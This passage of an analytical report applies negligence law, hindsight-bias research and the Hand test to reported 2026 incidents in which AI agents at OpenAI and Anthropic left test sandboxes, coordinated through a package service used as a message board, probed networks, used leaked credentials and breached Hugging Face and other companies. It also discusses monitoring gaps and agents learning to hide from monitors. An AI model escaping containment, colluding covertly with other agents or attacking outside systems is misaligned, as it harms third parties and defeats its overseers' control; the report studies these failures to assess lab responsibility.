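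A physician might know something that the case description leaves out, so Baron and Hershey also used simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings when he turned it down. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

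Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, each of whom saw only one result. The effect was large (*d* between 0.77 and 1.1), and *d* was still 0.64 among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Outcome bias has so far replicated more reliably than hindsight bias. People who review incidents, like these participants, see only one result, the one that occurred.

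### Remedies

Telling people to disregard the outcome does very little. In Fischhoff's experiment, the instruction reduced the bias from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Kamin and Rachlinski had the judge in their third group warn participants about hindsight and urge them to think of other ways events could have gone. In that group, 56 per cent held the city liable, compared with 58 per cent without the warning. Kamin and Rachlinski also review earlier studies in which neither urging people to try harder nor rewarding them for unbiased answers worked. Fischhoff (2025), in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect.

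Asking people to produce alternative outcomes themselves has had more success. Kamin and Rachlinski note that participants in the successful studies had to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or list facts that supported it, while their own participants only had to imagine alternatives. Oeberst and Goeckenjan write that the technique can reduce or even eliminate the bias, but they knew of no study that had tested it on judges deciding criminal negligence. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Their average covers many different methods, so this one could still work. An investigator could reasonably write out ways the project might have ended harmlessly, but this may not remove the bias.

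The most dependable remedy is to use assessors who do not know the outcome. Courts come closest when they split a trial so that the jury decides on fault before it hears about the damage. Kamin and Rachlinski cite some research suggesting that this reduces findings of liability, but the jurors still know that an accident occurred. Oeberst and Goeckenjan propose giving expert witnesses only the information that the defendant had at the time. They did not test the idea, and they concede that it would be impossible in a widely publicised case.

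### The opposite error

Some accidents were foreseeable, and some bad results are evidence of bad decisions, so people accused of carelessness are sometimes wrong to reply that everything looks obvious afterwards. Wittlin gives the example of drivers changing lanes. Most do it safely, and those who hit another car are much more likely to have been negligent. The kind of accident also matters. Careful surgical teams almost never leave a sponge inside a patient, so a forgotten sponge is much stronger evidence of carelessness than a heart attack after the operation.

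Wittlin argues that courts sometimes overcorrect for hindsight bias. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. A majority of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the jury should not learn the search result because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer's account. Excluding the result protected the officer from hindsight bias, but it also deprived the jury of evidence about what he had seen.

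Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome can be fair evidence when the decision-maker knows more than the person judging. Participants in their experiments knew everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the outcome should not have affected their judgments. In ordinary life the decision-maker often knows more and may have reason to hide it, so a bad outcome gives some indication of what they knew. After an agent incident, outsiders usually know less than the lab because it holds most of the records. The incident alone therefore justifies some suspicion, and the lab can reduce the need for it by publishing what its staff knew.

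A lab's strongest reply to a warning written before an incident is that it was one of many. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the American failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor, as writing that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. If an engineer wrote in June that agents were behaving strangely around a package service, the message was a warning whatever happened in July. But if staff wrote forty similar messages about projects that ended harmlessly, a careful manager might have given it little weight. A reader who sees only that one message cannot tell whether it stood out or was one of many.

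A judgment made without knowing the outcome is free of hindsight bias but can still be wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. If so, the planning group in the flood experiment may have been too ready to reject the operator.

### An outcome-blind panel

Both errors become harder to make if the people assessing a project do not know how it ended and can compare it with others. An investigator could organise such a panel in six steps:

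1. The investigator sets a cut-off date before the incident and writes down which records to collect, such as test plans, risk assessments, monitoring alerts, staff messages and the cost of proposed safeguards. For the OpenAI incident the cut-off would be 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet.
2. A records officer who does not know which project went wrong applies the same rule to the incident project and to, say, nineteen comparable projects with no known incident. The officer removes names and other identifying details.
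3. Reviewers with relevant expertise receive the files in random order. They know that the projects had different outcomes, but not how many went wrong.
4. Working alone, each reviewer estimates the probability of several specified kinds of harm and says which safeguards the project should have had, taking into account their cost and the purpose of the test.
5. Each reviewer also says whether any file seemed familiar and guesses which projects went wrong. The answers show whether the concealment worked.
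6. The investigator reveals the outcomes only after recording all the answers, and publishes the results for every file.

The comparison makes the answers easier to interpret. Take the question of whether a lab should have monitored a test as it ran.

| How many reviewers ask for monitoring | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Most for the incident project, few for the others | The danger stood out beforehand, and the plea of hindsight is weak |
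| Most for nearly every project | The lab's general practice was below the panel's standard, and this project was no worse than the rest |
| Few for any project | The incident looks careless mainly because people know that it happened |

The number of comparison files limits how much the ranking can prove. If nothing in the records distinguishes the incident project, it will still rank as the most worrying of twenty files one time in twenty, by chance. With only four comparison files, the chance is one in five. Adding reviewers makes each file's score more reliable but does not change these odds.

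Mixing the files also guards against reviewers who suspect the worst. Reviewers who receive a single file from an investigator will guess that something went wrong, and may then search it for the cause. If they receive twenty mixed files, a reviewer who treats every odd message as a warning sign will demand expensive safeguards for all twenty, and that pattern will be visible in the results.

### What the panel cannot repair

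The procedure depends on how the records were chosen. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they had read an outcome, and an investigator who knows the outcome will do the same when assembling a file. A file built by tracing the incident backwards will contain every message about the package service and few about the other problems that occupied staff that month. Hiding the outcome from the reviewers does not help, because the selection of records already points to it. The collection rule therefore has to cover whole categories of records and apply equally to every project. A lab that selects its own records may instead have a motive to leave warnings out.

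Some evidence never enters the records. Staff may have given warnings aloud, and a test without a monitor produces no alerts. A lab may therefore have fewer warnings on record because it looked for trouble less carefully. Reviewers can partly correct for this by asking what a careful lab would have recorded, since reasonable care includes finding out what one should have known.

The comparison projects may have had incidents that no one has discovered. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, and before then investigators could have included that test in such a panel as a project where nothing went wrong. Investigators would need to search the comparison projects for incidents as thoroughly as they searched the project under review.

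Publicity is a larger obstacle, because almost anyone qualified to assess the July incidents has read about them. Most experts would recognize a file about agents escaping through a package service even with OpenAI's name removed. Reviewers who had missed the details would still know that agents can break out of test environments, which they may have thought less likely in June. For well-known incidents, a panel can at best reduce the bias, for example by requiring reviewers to write down how each project could have ended harmlessly before they judge it.

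Labs could avoid much of this problem by collecting judgments in advance. Outside reviewers could assess a random sample of test plans before the tests ran, and the lab could store their dated answers. For some incidents, there would then be a record of what informed people had thought of the risk. Reviewers would not have to reconstruct their earlier views, and the lab could not later dismiss their warnings as hindsight.

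## What the labs knew before the incidents

*Foreseeability* is the question of whether a careful lab could have anticipated this kind of harm from what people knew at the time. The answer depends heavily on how one describes the harm.

Negligence law generally asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, without requiring the exact sequence of events. The homeowner with the icy roof needs to foresee that ice may slide off and hit someone, but not which chunk or which pedestrian. A stricter test would excuse every defendant, because nobody predicts an accident in full detail, and nobody could have predicted the July breach down to the flaw in the package service and the leaked credentials. It would also be too loose to ask only whether the labs could have foreseen an AI agent doing something harmful, since everyone had foreseen that for years and every defendant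 would fail the test.

How specific a lab's knowledge needed to be also depends on the precaution in dispute. A lab has to know about a particular flaw to patch it, but it can decide whether to watch a test as it runs, or to stop a run once an agent has left its sandbox, knowing only that agents may get out somehow and interfere with other people's systems.

At that level, OpenAI had foreseen the danger before any of the warnings arrived. In its technical report, OpenAI lists unauthorised outbound network activity among the risks that the sandbox's controls were meant to address. The warnings of May to July should have made the danger seem more likely.

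### OpenAI's warnings

The table lists the main signs that appeared before the breach. The third column relies on what OpenAI has disclosed about who noticed each sign.

| Date | What agents did | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service | Nobody | None |
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the service | Nobody | None |
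| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An internal team, which also saw message-board activity | Not described |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Security responders, after an automatic alert | Investigated, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Incident responders | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and told its supplier about the flaw they had found |

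The earliest signs came from ordinary work rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed files from Google Drive to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to trick the package service into making web requests on its behalf. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note asking others to upload it. Anyone who had read these records in May could have concluded that agents given impossible tasks would look for a way round their restrictions. But OpenAI appears to have pieced the events together only afterwards, so the records do not prove that anyone knew this at the time.

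On 13 May, an agent that did have permission to browse the web used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a missing file. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts that month and sent the site oddly formatted files, apparently to test its defences. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* quotes Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, calling this a "clear warning sign". The researchers found no evidence that the probing led to a breach, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed it in May.

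The observation in late May is different because a team inside OpenAI made it. The team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. From then on, someone at the company knew that the restrictions had failed in practice. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told or what it did next.

The alert of 27 June is harder to interpret. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program checks many entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Port sweeps are often an early step in an attack, but agents taking a hacking test are supposed to act like attackers, so an on-call engineer could reasonably expect some alerts of this type. According to OpenAI, however, the responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a "network pivot", meaning a stepping stone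 to other systems. Neither use was part of the test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI does not explain that advice. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the report contains essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. The omission matters because considering the danger and judging it small is a different mistake from never recognising it.

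By 5 July the evidence was much stronger. Responders investigating the outage found that someone had created an unauthorised permanent account in the package service and installed plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that the intruder had administrator-level control. The agents had gained that control on 26 June, the day before the port sweep alert. Over two days the responders revoked the agents' credentials, removed a shared password from new work, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software.

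OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

In the company's defence, the responders found the cause, closed it and warned the supplier quickly, as a competent security team would after a break-in. But this treated the problem as a software flaw. Another possibility was that the agents themselves were the problem and would look for another flaw once the tests resumed. The company could have considered this without knowing about the later flaws, because agents had just taken control of a shared service connected to the internet.

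### Knowledge divided between teams

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI explains the restart mainly by saying that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was, although an internal team had seen some of it in late May. In their Bloomberg report on these documents, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Metz and Stone wrote that the company "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the open internet.

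Whether that is fair depends on whether a leader or the company is being judged. A leader who had never heard of the May observation could not have acted on it. But the law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn through their work, if the information bears on their duties. Otherwise a company could avoid responsibility by keeping its departments from sharing information. Judging the company therefore means asking whether a careful company would have had a reliable way to get such an observation to the people who decide when to stop a test.

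The alert of 27 June weakens OpenAI's explanation further. If the technical report describes what the security responders understood that day, they had already identified the message board. Those responders then had to pass the information to the leaders of another response eight days later. OpenAI does not say whether the same people worked on both, and its blog post mentions only the team that made the observation in May.

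Combining the information might have changed the decision of 7 July. On its own, the July finding looked like a compromised service that needed repair, but it was the third time in about six weeks that staff had seen agents get round their restrictions, which is a reason to doubt that one more repair would hold. Still, the staff who dealt with the June alert apparently knew about the message board and let the run continue, so better communication might not have been enough.

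The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the newspaper, which saw the messages, executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson told the paper that the company takes such concerns seriously.

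The emails identified the missing precaution, adequate monitoring, but did not predict a breakout. If the newspaper's account is right, people with the authority to add monitoring had heard that it was inadequate, so we cannot explain their inaction by supposing that only other staff knew. Outsiders do not know how many other warnings the executives received or how many of those proved groundless.

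In a separate episode, agents linked to OpenAI posted thousands of messages, starting in May, on DseWiki, a little-used German website that anyone could edit. Reports differ on when the company found out. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that the researchers who uncovered the posts think OpenAI discovered them in June, because the site received visits from internet addresses associated with the company and posting then fell sharply. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that officials learned of the incident only weeks before September. Both accounts could be true if one team found the posts in June and did not tell senior staff.

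In its statement about the wiki, reproduced in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face incident it had seen "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways". It cites three of its own publications that describe such signs. Because OpenAI published this knowledge under its own name, it is hard to attribute it to a single team.

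### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But in a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have" done so.

"Could have" means only that the information existed and someone might have acted on it, which is true even if everyone behaved reasonably. "Should have" suggests that the response fell short of a standard, but both versions also mention hindsight, which makes it unclear which standard OpenAI had in mind. A driver stuck behind an accident might say "with hindsight, I should have taken the other road" without admitting to bad driving. So the blog post's wording is not a clear admission of negligence.

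OpenAI makes a more revealing admission in the second-to-last sentence of the same passage of the blog post. It says, without mentioning hindsight, that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. This is a criticism of the company's procedures as they stood at the time.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) mistakenly attributes the "should have" version to the report instead of the blog post. Anyone using the phrase as evidence should cite the blog post and include its words about hindsight.

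### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic had nothing comparable to the alert of 27 June. As far as it has disclosed, nobody there noticed any of the incidents until it began searching its records in July. The question in its case is what staff had reason to expect from the models and the test environment.

The labs knew a good deal about the models. Anthropic now blames the incidents on recklessness and biased reasoning, and it acknowledges that it had described both in earlier *system cards*, the documents in which a developer reports how a model behaved in testing. It also knew one likely cause, having found that flawed training tasks, especially those a model can pass only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking.

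By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to these tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use. It fixed those before using them again, but human reviewers had dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the incidents. All this gave its staff reason to expect that a model facing a hard test might ignore limits, but no reason to think that the internet connection in Irregular's test environment was open.

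The security drive that Anthropic began in early April is evidence that the company was taking care and that it knew about the risk. It had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its existing monitoring could not handle. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It would be unfair to treat the drive itself as an admission of earlier carelessness, for the same reasons that it would be unfair to treat a later fix as one.

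The reasons for the drive, however, applied at least as strongly to cyber evaluations, where models ran with fewer safeguards and sometimes on another company's computers. Anthropic admits that the drive did not cover them. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. For tests run after the drive began, Anthropic had recognised the danger in one part of its work but had not applied that knowledge to another. How serious that failure was depends partly on whether staff had good reason to believe that Irregular had closed the connection. The messages between the two companies about internet access would be the best evidence.

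The January incident came before both the April freeze and the security drive, so neither can show what Anthropic should have known by then.

### What others in the field knew

Outside researchers had also assembled a substantial record of agent incidents by the time of OpenAI's observation in late May. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its Frontier Risk Report, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* dates that report to May 2026 and notes that the cases included escapes from sandboxes.

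METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, so both companies had published evidence of the behaviour themselves. Anthropic's published cases are a much stronger warning of the later incidents than of the one in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Only one of those cases involved Opus 4.6, while seven involved Opus 4.7 and 13 involved Mythos Preview.

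The catalogue shows that the misbehaviour it describes was known across the industry. It does not show how often agents misbehave, because METR chose the cases that interested it most and did not count the runs in which nothing happened. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

People who build hacking agents say they saw breakouts much earlier. Snehal Antani, head of the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios for *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* about a prototype that a co-founder ran on his home network in 2019. The prototype logged in to a sound card's control page with a default password it had found online, then got past a badly configured firewall and began scanning other systems. Evan Peña of Armadin, another security company, described an agent that tried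 to break out of the virtual machine hosting a capture-the-flag exercise because it reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind it.

These accounts deserve some caution because both speakers run companies that sell defences, and they told their stories in August, when the July incidents were already widely known. Still, Peña's example is very close to what OpenAI's agents did, since they too left the exercise to find another way of passing it.

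### How much was new

OpenAI can fairly say that the agents used previously unknown software flaws and that some of what they did in July had no known precedent. It calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and attributes it to an unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their assignments.

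OpenAI has a good defense against the charge that it failed to patch its software, because the flaws were unknown. That defense is weaker against the charge that it failed to watch or stop the tests, since a lab can take those precautions without knowing which flaw an agent will use. A lab running a test like ExploitGym also has to allow for the possibility that the model will find such flaws, including in the lab's own systems.

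The scale of the agents' cooperation surprised even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in METR and Redwood Research's inquiry, first assumed that a few agents had broken out separately. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 had worked together against Hugging Face. Cotra was surprised even in hindsight, which is good evidence that few outsiders could have foreseen the scale.

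Cotra's surprise is weaker evidence about OpenAI, whose staff had seen signs of the message board that Cotra had not. Cotra was also surprised by the number of agents, their cooperation and their aims, not by an agent's ability to leave a sandbox and enter someone else's system. Negligence law generally does not require a defendant to have foreseen the extent of the harm, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable.

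OpenAI's later review of its training records found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe computer systems had increased while it was training a model that contributed to the attack. A careful lab has some duty to look for such trends. But by the time of the review, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so the review does not prove that its June monitors would have found these trends.

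The legal scholar Kate Klonick thinks the emphasis on novelty serves OpenAI. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 29 July 2026) argues that the company presented a failure of its own controls as proof of its models' power, and that the models got out because "someone left the door open".

The August report undermines that last claim, because the agents had to find and combine several unknown flaws. The phrase better fits Anthropic's tests, where the connection really was open. But the same report supports Klonick's broader criticism that talk of powerful models distracts from how the company was run. The more capable OpenAI believed its agents were, the more reason it had on 5 July to expect them to find another way out.

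## Which safeguards were available, and which a careful lab would have used

A lab that could foresee an agent leaving its sandbox was careless only if it failed to use a protection that was feasible and worth its cost. A protection was feasible if the lab could have used it at the time, given the technology, the cost and the purpose of the work. Purpose is the most disputed of these, because OpenAI and Anthropic both explain the missing safeguards by saying they needed to measure what their models could do.

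### How far the measurement defence reaches

The explanation only justifies leaving out protections that would have changed the score. Blocking filters and refusal training qualify, since both would make a strong model score poorly.

| Protection | Effect on the score | Does measurement justify leaving it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that blocks attacks | Hides ability | Yes |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Hides ability | Yes |
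| Isolation from the internet | None, unless the test needs the open internet | Not in these tests |
| Monitor that alerts a person | None | No |
| Monitor that ends a run | Loses valid runs when it raises a false alarm | In part |
| Written limits on targets | Probably small | Hardly |
| A way to stop runs | None until someone uses it | No |

Isolation sometimes spoils a test by making it less realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes an industry debate over whether to let models online during cyber tests, which would make the tests more realistic but riskier. AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection for realism. OpenAI and Anthropic can't give that reason for the tests that went wrong, because both companies meant to keep those models off the internet.

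OpenAI gives a different reason for the package service through which its agents got out. Some research required installing software, and OpenAI writes that its controls "balanced security and utility" given how it understood the threat at the time. This partly justifies the service even when the aim is to measure what an agent can do, since an agent may fail only because it lacks the right software. But an agent that needs to fetch packages doesn't need to leave files where other agents can read them, and this service allowed both. OpenAI could have installed the common packages beforehand or served them from a store that was read-only for agents.

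A monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person cannot change a score. A monitor that also ends runs might change one by mistaking permitted hacking, such as the constant scanning and probing in a hacking test, for an escape. Anthropic's current rules for outside evaluators address this by giving the monitor the scope of the exercise, so that it can distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. Ending a run loses little useful data if the agent really has left its task. OpenAI says ExploitGym is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a weakness itself, rather than get the answer another way, so a run was no longer measuring that ability once the agent was hunting for answers on Hugging Face.

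Another objection to monitors is that a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it during training may learn to hide from the monitor. For this reason, Anthropic modified its new classifier before using it in training. Capability evaluations do not change the model, so this objection does not justify leaving them unmonitored.

Written limits are the easiest safeguard in the table to add. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access but, as Anthropic admits, set no limits on where it could look for the flag. A sentence naming the permitted targets would not have made Claude worse at attacking them. After its own incident, OpenAI found that its products' standard instructions and surrounding software could cut agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. That comparison measured misconduct, not ability, so it does not show whether the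 same instructions would also have made the agents less persistent at the real task.

Written limits make sense as an addition to isolation, but they are a poor substitute for it, because an agent can ignore them. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* gives an example from its author's own work as a software developer. The developer's coding agent published code without asking. The developer then forbade this in capital letters, in a file that the agent read at the start of every session, and the agent did it again. It still had permission to publish, and the computer did not enforce the written ban.

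OpenAI could already stop individual runs. Its on-call staff considered doing so on 27 June but advised that it wasn't necessary. Stopping everything was harder. Staff began halting the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, and then found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The company-wide halting tool that OpenAI is now building would therefore have taken substantial engineering work in June, unlike halting one suspicious evaluation.

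Two further checks would have improved the measurement, and Anthropic now asks its partners to do both. The first is to confirm that every challenge has a solution, since agents facing an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for one. A lab also needs a known solution to tell hard tasks from broken ones. It can't simply drop every task that no model has solved, such as the 198 in ExploitGym, because the test should detect a first success on one of them. The second check is to have the model under test try to break out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

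### The coverage gaps

The clearest evidence that a safeguard was feasible is that the lab was already using it elsewhere. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these evaluations. OpenAI's stated reason is that it had historically aimed this monitoring at coding rather than research work, which is a matter of priorities and unrelated to getting accurate scores.

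OpenAI had network and security tools, which raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but no automated monitor that read the agents' reasoning. Such a monitor would have mattered because suspicious traffic is normal in this kind of test, where an agent scanning a network may be doing its job. An agent's reasoning can show that it has gone beyond its job, for example if it writes that it is attacking an outside company with a leaked password.

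The old monitor was already in use elsewhere, but it might not have worked in a hacking test without changes. Its designers built it to notice misconduct by agents writing software, and a monitor that treats every attack as misconduct would be useless in a test that consists of attacks. OpenAI would have had to adapt it, but adapting an existing tool is less work than inventing one, and OpenAI had the people who built it.

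Anthropic's gap was wider because it had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment and generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It applied a higher standard elsewhere in the company. By early summer its computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic by default, and since developing Mythos Preview it had used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

A lab can estimate how often common problems occur by reviewing a random sample of transcripts, but sampling is a weak protection against rare ones. Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006. If a reviewer had read a random tenth of the transcripts and recognised every harmful run in the sample, the chance of seeing at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 per cent. With a sample of one in a hundred, it would have been about 6 per cent.

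A full review of the transcripts was possible, so Anthropic cannot argue that there were too many to go through. Its July search found three incidents within a day, the earliest from April. In the company's favour, it knew by then what to look for, because OpenAI had just described a similar event. The search also missed the January incident, so a full review in May might have missed incidents too.

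### What the protections cost

Evaluations generally use far less computing power than training. The extra 20 per cent or so of computing power that OpenAI's new monitoring needs would therefore be a modest amount for a hacking test, even though the company gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy.

Delay was a greater burden. OpenAI paused training of its latest models for two weeks and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI says the whole effort came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic accepted comparable disruption in the spring, when it reassigned about 150 product engineers, took some researchers off model training and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

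OpenAI's bill covers rebuilding a damaged research network, hardening the rest and preparing for a more capable model. Anthropic's covers a company-wide reform that left out the evaluations. Neither bill therefore shows what the missing precaution would have cost. Several of the relevant measures cost very little by comparison. For example, before the first run, someone at Anthropic or at Irregular, its supplier, could have tried to open an outside web page from inside the test environment.

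Anthropic's spring effort was also large enough that the company could probably have spared a few of those engineers for the tests in which its models ran with the fewest safeguards.

### The Hand test

American lawyers often weigh the burden of a precaution against its benefit with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with its cargo. The barge owner's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

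Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit had to decide whether the owner shared the blame. He compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that in such a busy harbour the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so lawyers who use the formula today usually take P as the amount by which the precaution reduces the chance of loss.

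Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that monitoring a series of tests costs $2 million and a breach would do $50 million of damage. The monitoring breaks even if it cuts the chance of a breach by 4 percentage points, since 4 per cent of $50 million is $2 million. If it would stop three quarters of breaches, its value depends on how likely a breach was without it, and warnings change that estimate.

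| What the lab knows | Chance of a breach without monitoring | Cut from monitoring | Loss avoided on average | Is the $2 million required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 2.7% | 2 points | $1 million | No |
| Break-even | 5.3% | 4 points | $2 million | Evenly balanced |
| Serious warnings | 20% | 15 points | $7.5 million | Yes |

The monitor and its price are the same in every row, so if a lab received serious warnings between April and July, going without the monitor could be reasonable in April and negligent in July. The dates of OpenAI's warnings therefore matter a great deal.

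A lab may reply that it already had another layer of protection. If the danger is again 20 per cent and isolation alone stops three quarters of breaches, a 5 per cent chance remains. Monitoring then cuts that chance by only 3.75 points, which is worth $1.875 million, slightly less than monitoring costs. If isolation stops only half of breaches, monitoring cuts the chance by 7.5 points and is worth $3.75 million. The case for a second layer therefore depends on how far the lab can trust the first. On 5 July OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of a service on which the isolation depended, which was strong evidence that the first layer was weaker than they had thought.

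The formula accounts for the measurement defence in B. The burden of a blocking filter includes the harm that could follow if a lab underestimates its model and releases it with too little protection. That harm can be enormous, so leaving filters off can be reasonable even in a dangerous test. Checking that the connection is closed doesn't add this burden. If the check cost $20,000 and the possible loss were $50 million, it would be worth doing even if it cut the chance of that loss by only 0.04 percentage points.

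The case for a precaution also depends heavily on whether one considers a single run or the whole programme. In Anthropic's July review, about one run in 23,500 ended in unauthorised access. At that rate, the danger in any one run is negligible, but one would expect six such runs across the programme. The programme is the right unit because checking an environment's connections protects every run in it. Nobody knew the rate beforehand, but Anthropic knew that it ran these tests many thousands of times.

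The result of a Hand test is only as reliable as the estimates put into it. Kamin and Rachlinski's flood experiment was in effect a Hand test, and knowing about the flood was enough to make many people judge the precaution warranted. Neither lab has published an estimate of the chance of a breach that it made beforehand. The size of the loss is just as uncertain. The agents in July took a limited amount of data, but an agent with administrator-level access to the same systems could have done far more damage. A careful lab has to count the harm that might have occurred, including harm to strangers who gain nothing from the test.

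### Yardsticks for reasonable care

Because courts rarely have reliable numbers, they also compare a defendant's conduct with outside standards, most obviously the custom of the industry. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following custom helps a defendant but does not guarantee a win.

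The leading American case on that limit is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Hand also decided. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, although a suitable set was cheap. Hand held the owners responsible anyway. He reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts decide what care requires.

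Choi's *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) applies the same principle to AI. A developer can't plead ignorance of a technique in common use, and complying with industry standards does not excuse it if the whole industry takes too few precautions. But the law would not expect a developer to adopt cutting-edge research before it is established in practice. On this view, no one could have demanded in June that OpenAI use the multistage monitor it introduced in August, but they could have demanded the older chain-of-thought monitors it was running every day.

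If no lab monitored all of its hacking tests as they ran in June, the labs would be in the tug owners' position and would have to explain why a tool they owned and trusted for other work was unsuitable for this work. Their position would be worse in one respect, because the tug owners had not bought radios, whereas OpenAI already had monitoring for some of its work.

Choi also describes an alternative that would suit the labs better. Because experts in medicine and law disagree about what is best, the law judges doctors and lawyers by *customary care*, which makes them liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession. Choi thinks this standard arguably fits AI better, since practices there are changing fast. Labs would still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, and experts would have to testify in court about what the custom is, which outsiders now mostly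 have to guess.

The number of labs with similar incidents is poor evidence of a custom. Tech Trenches also includes Google, which confirmed in September that its Gemini model had reached three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it found in public code in the others, and it stopped each time. The Next Web (2026) treats the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as "a single point of failure", because so many of them trace back to Irregular. If several labs trusted the same supplier to close the same connection, they may all have made the same mistake, so the incidents don't show that each lab had considered the risk and accepted it. They do suggest that relying on a supplier's word was common, which helps Anthropic under a customary standard but much less under *The T.J. Hooper*.

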